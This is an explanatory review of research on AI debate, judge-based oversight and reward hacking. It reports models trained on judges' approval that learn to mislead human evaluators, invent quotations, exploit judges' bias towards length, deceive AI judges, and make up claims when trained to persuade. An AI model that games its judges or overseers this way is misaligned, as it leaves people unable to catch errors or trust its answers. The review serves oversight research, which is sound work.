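Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a specific claim was true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds and judged the claim again. The AI systems had reference sources, which gave them information that most participants lacked.

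Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates and went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies. The 10-point difference in final accuracy is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points higher among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics could be chance (p = 0.2). About half of the 15.2-point gap arose because consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views by 7.5 points, while debate raised it by 6.9. A direct test of whether debate's advantage differed between the two groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

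The consultancy results suggest that, without an opponent, truth was more persuasive than falsehood on average. From the figures that Rahman and colleagues give, participants believed about 84 per cent of right consultants and 63 per cent of wrong ones. Right consultants changed the minds of 75 per cent of people who started with the wrong answer, and wrong consultants talked 51 per cent of people out of a right one. An opponent offers some protection against losing a right answer. Participants with mainstream views abandoned one in 22.9 per cent of consultancies but only 8.6 per cent of debates.

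Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 participants in five conditions, using ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about. They balanced each condition so that roughly half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim about the subject, with up to 100 words a turn.

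Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that chance easily explains. The gain from debate is encouraging, but that group started below chance, so ignoring the debate and guessing the second time would have raised their accuracy to about 50 per cent anyway. With roughly a hundred people in the group, the final score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing.

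When small groups voted after a debate, their accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, or from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when votes were weighted by confidence (p = 0.028 for each). Discussing the debate together before answering made almost no difference.

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to AI judges. The next table gives the results for judges that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after | p |
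|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge but greatly reduced the small Gemma model's. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate with debate, but that drop could be due to chance. Consultancy significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent (p = 0.041), so these figures give no reason to prefer consultancy to debate.

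The researchers also gave AI judges a system prompt with a true or a false belief about each subject. Before the debate, these judges were right only about half the time. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and of GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, but had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.2. The prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A judge that stuck to the false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction, so these results are weaker evidence about persuasion than those from human judges.

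AI judges also persuaded one another of falsehoods. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some judges started with the right answer and some with the wrong one, and they discussed the debate after reading it. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, lone judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one. Varied panels therefore look safer than copies of one judge, but the researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which helped.

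### Why the results conflict

Debate raised a language model judge's accuracy by 28 percentage points in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, but by at most 5.5 points for the judges in the table above. Much of this difference is due to how accurate the judges were without any arguments. The judge in the experiment by Khan and colleagues couldn't see the story and started at 48 per cent, so it had a lot to learn from the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 probably saw most of the relevant facts in training and started at 85 per cent, so its accuracy could rise by at most 15 points but fall by up to 85.

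When the experimenters hide a text from the judge, each debater can quote part of it, and a program can check the quotations. But if the judge can see everything, a debater can help only by noticing something the judge missed. The critics in the programming experiments therefore had to be better than the judge to be of any use.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn much from it, while small open models may be unable to evaluate its arguments. But the human participants presumably knew the least and still seemed to benefit, so the explanation holds only if people can evaluate arguments about unfamiliar subjects better than small language models can. The experiment didn't vary the gap directly, and Carro and colleagues call their explanation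 tentative.

The choice of comparison also matters, because ordinary consultancy is wrong half the time by design, while a real AI system is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied the more realistic case with 192 participants and a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. All could talk to the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

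Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, though it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This happened whether or not they had the model's advice on how to check its claims. Recchia and colleagues had expected confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe, and automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right.

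It is surprisingly hard to beat simply trusting such a model. If the model is right with probability m, a judge who believes it at rates r and w has

accuracy = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − w).

For example, a judge might believe 80 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones. In ordinary consultancy, where m is a half, this judge is right 65 per cent of the time, which looks useful compared with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. When m is 75 per cent, the same judge is right 72.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 75 per cent achieved by accepting every answer.

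Recchia and colleagues found signs of this when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed either one alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly than those who exchanged only one. People with the chatbot may have done well partly by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model.

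That rule is fine for someone who just wants answers from a reliable model, but it isn't oversight, because an overseer who accepts everything can't catch the model's mistakes or notice if a new model starts to deceive. Ordinary consultancy is a reasonable test of whether a judge could resist a misleading adviser. Trusting the model is a better baseline for whether a method helps people today, and a method could easily do well on only one of these comparisons.

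### Optimising the solver and the critic

A judge can become more accurate without the debaters' own answers getting any better. For training, the answers matter more, since developers would normally use the trained model without a debate. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), measured the effect on answers with a search that works like the maximum of minimums in the theory of debate:

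1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker model reads each solution with one critique and gives the probability that the solution is right.
3. For each solution, the researchers calculate the score it would get after the most damaging of, say, ten randomly drawn critiques.
4. They then calculate how often the highest-scoring of n randomly drawn solutions is actually right.

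Increasing the number of critiques or solutions strengthens one side's search without affecting the other's. The experiment covered 28 questions from programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematics.

When the judge read only the solution, a solver that searched harder on the programming problems produced solutions that the judge liked more but that were less often right. Adding a critique, even one chosen at random, stopped this decline. Choosing the most damaging critique made no clear difference. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on mathematics. There were too few questions to rule out that a stronger critic helps a little, or that it would help more against a solver that searched harder.

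Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained both players instead of searching among samples. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdict is the reward. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right and did not change during training. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

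On problems outside the training set, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent when it trained with the critic and 72.6 per cent without one. Training with the right answers as the reward gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between training without a critic and training with the right answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate's peak is higher than the peak without a critic.

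The researchers care more about what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth, and accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy and the verdicts' relation to the truth stayed roughly steady. This matters because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know to stop training at the peak.

The result depended on limiting how much the critic could say. In preliminary runs with no limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer text. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words. They think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. The drawback of the limit is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

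Even short critiques were often dishonest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The critic learned to make up quotations, falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and write in capitals, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply raised the weak judge's accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with no reply, although the solver's replies were also full of capitals and accusations.

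A solver could improve even while the critic lied about its work, possibly because a bluff takes about the same number of votes from right and wrong solutions. The right ones would then still score higher on average, and training would still favour them. This benefit would disappear if a critic learned to bluff more convincingly against right solutions.

The experiment also included a critic that trained with the right answers. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but it improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the right verdict. In terms of the simple model, the best argument for the true verdict may have had a low score, or it may have been hard to find, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

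### How far this is from a perfect search

The search in these experiments was weak compared with Christiano's imaginary Opt. If a model writes a particular misleading argument once in a million attempts, a sample of 16 arguments will almost never include it. The programming and puzzle experiment used a larger pool, of 50 solutions, but the best of ten drawn from that pool was its top-scoring solution only about 18 per cent of the time.

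Training can go further, because each update changes what the model is likely to write next. The critics came to rely on length and invented quotations in this way, though the original model might rarely have used them. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger debaters might also learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can find.

The debaters' own beliefs are another difference. In earlier work, Carro and others found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they defend what they already believe. Developers also train most of these models to be truthful. If a model usually believes the right answer, part of the advantage of arguing for the truth in these experiments may come from the model's reluctance or inability to argue well for the wrong answer. A perfect optimiser has neither limitation, so this part of the advantage would disappear.

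A word limit wouldn't restrain Opt much either, since there are about 2^7,000 possible texts of 150 words. Training found a few that misled the judge, and Opt would find the most misleading one.

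## Training a model to convince when nobody argues back

Developers who train a language model on a judge's approval usually do so without an opponent. The method is reinforcement learning, and a common version repeats these steps many times:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, perhaps eight.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score.
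4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

None of these steps involves the truth. Training raises the model's average score, Σ π(x)J(x), where π(x) is the probability that the model writes the text x and J(x) is the judge's score for it. This average is highest when the model writes only top-scoring texts, the ones that Opt, Christiano's imaginary search box, would return. Real training falls short of this maximum because it can reinforce only what the model happens to write.

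Training can still lead the model to write texts that the original model would almost never produce. Suppose a misleading answer needs six unusual features, and the model includes each of them independently in one answer out of ten. All six appear together in only one answer in a million, but any particular feature has a 57 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight answers. If each feature raises the score a little by itself, training can make them common one after another. If they raise the score only in combination, training can't reinforce them until the model happens to write all six in the same answer.

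Approval tends to rise whether the answers become better or just more convincing, so researchers need an answer key that plays no part in training. As in the formula for proof graders, a is the share of answers that are right, and c and e are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

approval = ac + (1 − a)e, and gap = approval − a = (1 − a)e − a(1 − c).

The gap is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. Zhou (2026) points out in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that this gap can never exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, no judge can overstate its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, even one that accepts every answer.

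When the gap between approval and accuracy grows, accuracy may have risen more slowly than approval, stayed level or fallen. To find out whether the judge is responsible, researchers can repeat the training but reward answers that match the answer key. If accuracy rises in that control but not when the model is trained on the judge's approval, the judge's errors are the likely cause.

### Human evaluators with a time limit

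Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap with people as judges. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. One small model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

During training, automatic scores replaced human judgments. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the score depended on a couple of simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on such tests.

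Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could read the passage. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
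| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the model more convincing but barely changed its share of right answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. In the first row, people ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

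The evaluators kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. But the time limit probably matters a lot. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through only a fifth of that in three minutes. People with an hour might have caught many of the mistakes, but an overseer who could study every question for as long as necessary would have little use for the model's argument.

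When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect scores caused the larger rise. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on their own model. A detector that catches deception trained in on purpose may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made convincing.

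### AI judges without an answer key

Zhou's experiment involved no people. The model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each school mathematics question and judged them without a reference answer. It then trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. To keep accuracy low, Zhou instructed the model to answer without reasoning at length first.

On 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Most of the final 74-point gap between approval and accuracy existed before training, because the judge already accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers. Training raised that share to about 91 per cent and widened the gap by 23 points. In a control that rewarded correct answers, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

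The formula predicts that more accurate models will have smaller gaps, and they did. When the model could reason before answering, it was right 76 to 88 per cent of the time and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. The failure also didn't occur in every run with a different model, Gemma-3-12B. Approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of the five runs and did not rise in the other two.

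Selection without training has a similar effect. Zhou had a judge choose among up to 16 programs for each programming problem. With one program per problem, approval exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the success rate rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

Adding more judges was not enough to catch the trained model's errors. Zhou showed its wrong mathematics answers to judges from three model families, and in one run 55 per cent of them convinced all three. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share. That may be part of the explanation, but the larger problem is that each judge was too lenient. Individually, they accepted 91, 57 and 92 per cent of these answers, so even if their errors had been completely independent, all three would have accepted 47 per cent. Training against all three judges at once didn't help,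 as their joint acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 per cent.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution and reject it if in doubt, but the judge still accepted 72 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers. A small change to the procedure cut this to 1.2 per cent. The judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, although it could see the model's answer the whole time.

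If the judge works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7 per cent here. The judge accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers, so it was not working independently when it "recomputed" the solution.

Zhou also used a version of this check as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the model's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the model's accuracy didn't improve much.

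The drawback for oversight is that the judge must be able to do the task. In the main experiment, the judge could reason and solved 93 per cent of the problems, while the model it judged had to answer without reasoning and was right only 20 per cent of the time. An overseer is usually less capable than the model it oversees. On the programming problems, answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points, but it increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 to 64 because most of that judge's own programs were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it doesn't yet work for plans or essays.

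### When accuracy falls

In some experiments the answers did get worse. For example, when Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, as a comparison with debate, its accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The solver began slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 67 per cent and overtook it before the decline, so the judge's feedback was useful for a while.

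Even when the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training on the judge's approval overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the same peak before it declined. Early in training, solving the problem was probably an easier way to earn approval than misleading the judge.

The judge stayed fixed during training, but as the solver's answers changed, the judge checked them more superficially, and its visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A weaker judge's verdicts stopped tracking correctness sooner. Showing the judge two solutions side by side also sped up the failure, because it chose between them partly on grounds other than correctness.

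Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared eight judges. Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on school mathematics using a judge whose only output was a verdict on whether the final answer was correct. The next table shows the results for the smaller model over 150 training steps. The second column gives the chance that, at the start of training, the judge scored a random right answer above a random wrong one.

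| Judge | Initial chance of ranking a right answer higher | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
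| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

With the best judge, approval rose and accuracy stayed level. With the worst judges, the model lost most of its ability to solve the problems, while the judges accepted almost everything. Each figure in the last column comes from 200 problems, so the drop from 33 to 30 per cent could be due to chance, but the largest drops could not.

The control, which rewarded correct answers, didn't detectably improve the smaller model either, so that model's lack of progress under the best judge (first row) isn't due to the judge. The larger model gained about 5 points on 500 problems when rewarded for correct answers, but under the best judge its accuracy ended where it had started, at 61 per cent.

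A developer could easily have missed this. Language models normally choose each next word partly at random, and accuracy on answers sampled this way rose early in almost every run. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it had risen 13 points for the smaller model and 23 for the larger. But when the models always chose the most likely next word, accuracy hardly changed. Training had mostly made the samples less random, and it did the same when the reward was correctness.

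### Judge quality or the gap in ability

Wang asked whether a judge fails quickly because it is bad at judging or because it is weak compared with the model it judges. Kenton and colleagues found that weaker judges fail faster, but this fits both explanations, because making a judge worse also makes it weaker relative to the model.

To separate them, Wang compared two pairings. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has 6.3 times as many parameters as the smaller model, and the 7-billion-parameter judge has 4.9 times as many as the larger model. If relative size were decisive, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, the 7-billion-parameter judge lasted 3.5 times as long before it began accepting half of the wrong answers of a kind it would once have rejected. A second comparison gave a similar result.

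This is inconclusive evidence against the gap as the main cause. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, better judges accepted fewer additional wrong answers (correlation −0.69), but Wang couldn't statistically separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve the problems about as well as the model. The experiment therefore hardly tested the case that matters most to overseers, in which the judge is much weaker than the model.

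A judge's size is also a poor guide to its quality. The Qwen judge, with 7 billion parameters, later accepted 37 per cent of the wrong answers it would initially have rejected. The figure was 67 per cent for the Llama judge, with 8 billion parameters, and 85 per cent for the OLMo judge, with 7 billion.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Accuracy fell most steeply when the reward involved no judge. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward formula that counted citations, legal terms and words. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent as the reward rose. By the final step, 476, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50 per cent before training to 7 per cent.

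Accuracy fell because the trained model had stopped answering most questions. Overall accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by accuracy on those questions, and it went from 0.900 × 0.556 to 0.109 × 0.657. The 50 per cent score before training is what guessing would achieve. The model answered only about 35 questions after training, too few to tell whether its legal ability had changed.

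The formula rewarded length, so the texts grew until they reached the 256-token limit, which may have cut off the answer at the end. Truthfulness did fall in this experiment, but this is weak evidence about persuasion because the formula didn't assess the argument. A judge that gave any weight to getting an answer would have penalised most of these texts.

### When another AI judge measures the result

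Essays and advice, unlike mathematics and yes-or-no questions, have no answer keys, so developers often measure their quality with a stronger AI judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with the model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge. Smaller judges learned to predict its scores and then provided the reward for training other models.

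Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Models trained with them got higher and higher scores from their own judge but lower ones from the gold standard. Other judges reasoned before scoring, and models trained with them also scored very well with the gold standard. If the researchers had looked only at the scores, they might have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

Reading the outputs showed that the models had learned to deceive AI judges, including the one used as the gold standard. The deception also worked on a public test of creative writing in which GPT-4.1 compares answers. There, a model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

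Testing the judges on ordinary texts gave little warning of this, because after their own training both kinds of judge agreed with the gold standard to a similar degree. Their differences became clear only when another model optimised against them. Liu and colleagues measured approval by a better judge rather than truth, so the experiment can't show how much the quality of the answers changed, but it does show that a second AI judge is a poor substitute for an answer key if the same text can mislead both judges.

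### Political persuasion and factual accuracy

Political opinions have no answer key either, but the factual claims in a political argument can be right or wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults took part in experiments in which 19 language models tried to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. An AI system with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84).

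To make some models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change. For open models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. For commercial models, the gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points.

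This loss of accuracy is small, but the selection was also weak. The difference was larger when a prompt told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence. The model became more persuasive, but 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training method. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they multiply the study's averages.

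| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The most persuasive conversations contained about three times as many accurate claims as usual and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

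The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, persuasion rose with the total number of claims, and the number of false claims made no detectable difference after controlling for that total. The models seem to have made more mistakes because they made more claims, and nothing in the selection penalised mistakes.

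For conspiracy theories, however, Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote a theory by more than half. This is probably because facts can support most political positions but few conspiracy theories. If so, an accuracy rule would weaken a model mainly when it argues for a falsehood, which is what an overseer wants. It would barely weaken a one-sided case on a political question with real evidence on both sides.

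### Penalising dishonest persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a small model to persuade an AI juror to convict. The cases came from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model played the prosecutor and had three turns to argue, using a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was essentially the increase in the juror's estimate of the probability of conviction. Because the juror was an AI model, the results may not apply to people.

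With a stubborn juror, who started at 10 per cent, an untrained prosecutor with 4 billion parameters raised the probability by 49 points, and one with 8 billion raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points. Claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training also made fabrication more common in house sales and nutrition advice, two settings the models had not trained on.

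Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't depend on whether a method was honest. Not every fabrication was a deliberate lie. As training went on, the prosecutors became worse at recognising invented claims, even though the later ones were easier to spot.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Instructions and honest examples.** Telling the models which methods were acceptable, and first training some of them on honest arguments, reduced dishonesty at the start. Much of this effect disappeared once they trained on belief alone.
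- **Training to recognise fabrications.** The models became almost perfect at this but used about as many dishonest methods as before.
- **A penalty in the reward.** An AI auditor looked for 11 kinds of distortion or pressure, and each kind it found cost the prosecutor 0.3. Three of them would cancel the reward for taking the juror from 10 per cent to certainty.

After 200 steps, the penalty had reduced the number of dishonest methods per trial by 55 to 57 per cent. Adding honest examples from a stronger model increased the reduction to 72 per cent for the smaller prosecutor and 61 per cent for the larger. Most of the improvement came from the prosecutors putting less pressure on the juror. Distortion of the evidence was harder to remove.

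The penalty also made the prosecutor less persuasive. The change in the juror's belief grew by only 26 to 49 per cent during training with the penalty, whereas without it the change grew by 76 per cent for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger. The comparison is rough because the runs started from different prompts. An overseer may accept or even welcome this loss, since part of the extra persuasion came from unsupported claims.

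The choice of auditor raises a more serious doubt, because the same AI model played the juror, imposed the penalty and counted the dishonest methods afterwards. The prosecutor could therefore avoid the penalty either by being honest or by being dishonest in ways that this model doesn't recognise. An auditor that played no part in the training could show how much of the improvement was real.

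## Betting on what the judge would conclude after full study

Training a model on a judge's approval rewards whatever convinces the judge at that moment. The reward could instead depend on what the judge would conclude after studying the matter in full. In the contract example, a hurried judge gives the quotation from clause 3 a score of 80. A judge who spent a week on all 300 pages would find the annex and give the same quotation a very low score, so anyone who expected that study would have no reason to offer the quotation.

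*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on a shopping chatbot. The chatbot knew the features of three products, and shoppers had to ask it about them. One version was trained on ratings that shoppers gave right after the conversation, and the other on ratings they gave after finding out whether their purchase met their requirement, such as an 8K screen. During training, a language model played the shoppers and simulated what happened to them. Then 200 people each tried one of the two versions.

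| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. On this scale, people who used the first chatbot would have done better on average by buying nothing, although they rated it as highly as the other chatbot at the time.

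A shopper soon finds out whether a screen has 8K resolution, but for most arguments the nearest equivalent to that check is a long study by the judge. Such study seems to help. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) found that people gave better answers when estimating quantities and checking politicians' statements if they had more time to think and research. But an overseer can't study every question at length.

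### Alice, Bob and Judy

Christiano proposed a way round this in *Of arguments and wagers*, which he wrote in 2014 and reposted in 2020. In his example, Alice thinks a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, Bob disagrees, and each wants to convince Judy, who has much less time than they do. Suppose at first that Judy could settle the question given enough time to think.

1. Judy offers both of them a bet. Whoever wins the argument gets $100, and whoever loses pays $100.
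2. If either refuses, she treats the matter as settled and hears no arguments.
3. If both accept, she hears them out and decides whom she agrees with.
4. She settles the bets according to her decision.

Alice and Bob are betting on what Judy will believe, which may not be the truth.

Judy can learn more by varying the odds. Suppose Alice and Bob would each risk $200 to win $100, because each is at least two-thirds sure of winning. If Judy takes both bets, she collects $200 from the loser and pays $100 to the winner, so she makes $100 whatever she decides. She keeps raising the stakes until either Alice and Bob come to accept nearly the same odds, which she can use as her probability, or her guaranteed profit becomes large enough to pay for her time and she studies the question.

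### Studying one dispute in a hundred

Judy can save more time by studying only one dispute in a hundred. Advocates bet on every dispute, then she chooses at random which ones to study and cancels the bets on the rest. If a full study takes ten hours, a hundred disputes take her about ten hours instead of a thousand.

Because most bets are now cancelled, the stakes have to be a hundred times higher to have the same effect. If $10 would be enough when Judy studies everything, each side must now stake $1,000. Suppose Alice is honest, Bob is not, and p is the chance that Judy would side with Alice after full study. Alice's expected gain from an even bet is

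1/100 × [p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000] = $10 × (2p − 1),

and Bob's is the same amount with the opposite sign.

| Dispute | Chance that Judy sides with Alice after full study | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract, where study turns up the annex | 95% | +$9 | −$9 |
| A question with weak evidence on both sides | 60% | +$2 | −$2 |
| A contract with a forged amendment that Judy can't detect | 10% | −$8 | +$8 |

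Under the ordinary contract, Bob breaks even only at odds of 19 to 1, and by asking for those odds he admits that he expects to lose. He might still take an even bet if Judy's belief were worth more than $9 to him, so Judy has to consider the value of the lie when she sets the stakes. If she forgot to scale up the stakes and left them at $10, Bob would lose only nine cents per dispute on average, and almost any lie would be worth telling. In the forgery case, Alice should refuse to bet even though she is right.

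One commenter objected that when the stakes are high, the odds would depend on whether Alice or Bob was richer and so more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that the scheme works as long as one of them will risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If neither will, Judy can give each of them a budget of "attention points" to bet instead, with each point worth perhaps a minute of her time.

The same commenter pointed out that Alice and Bob might cooperate to mislead Judy. Christiano accepted that the scheme relies on some expert being willing to argue for the truth.

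### Arguments that Judy couldn't evaluate alone

In the cases so far, Judy could have settled the question herself, given time. For questions she couldn't settle that way, Christiano lets the advocates bet on parts of an argument. For example, Alice might summarise what a study shows, and Bob might reply that the study's analysis is too poor to use. They then bet on which statement Judy would find the more helpful summary. Judy either studies that smaller dispute or accepts the odds and moves on. If the smaller dispute is also too complicated for her, the advocates can divide it again.

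Christiano's example is the number of trees in North America. Alice and Bob give figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. If Bob lies about one country, Alice bets against him. They then divide that country into regions, and keep dividing until they reach a single hill, where Judy can count the trees. Bob knows this, so he shouldn't be willing to stake much on the lie.

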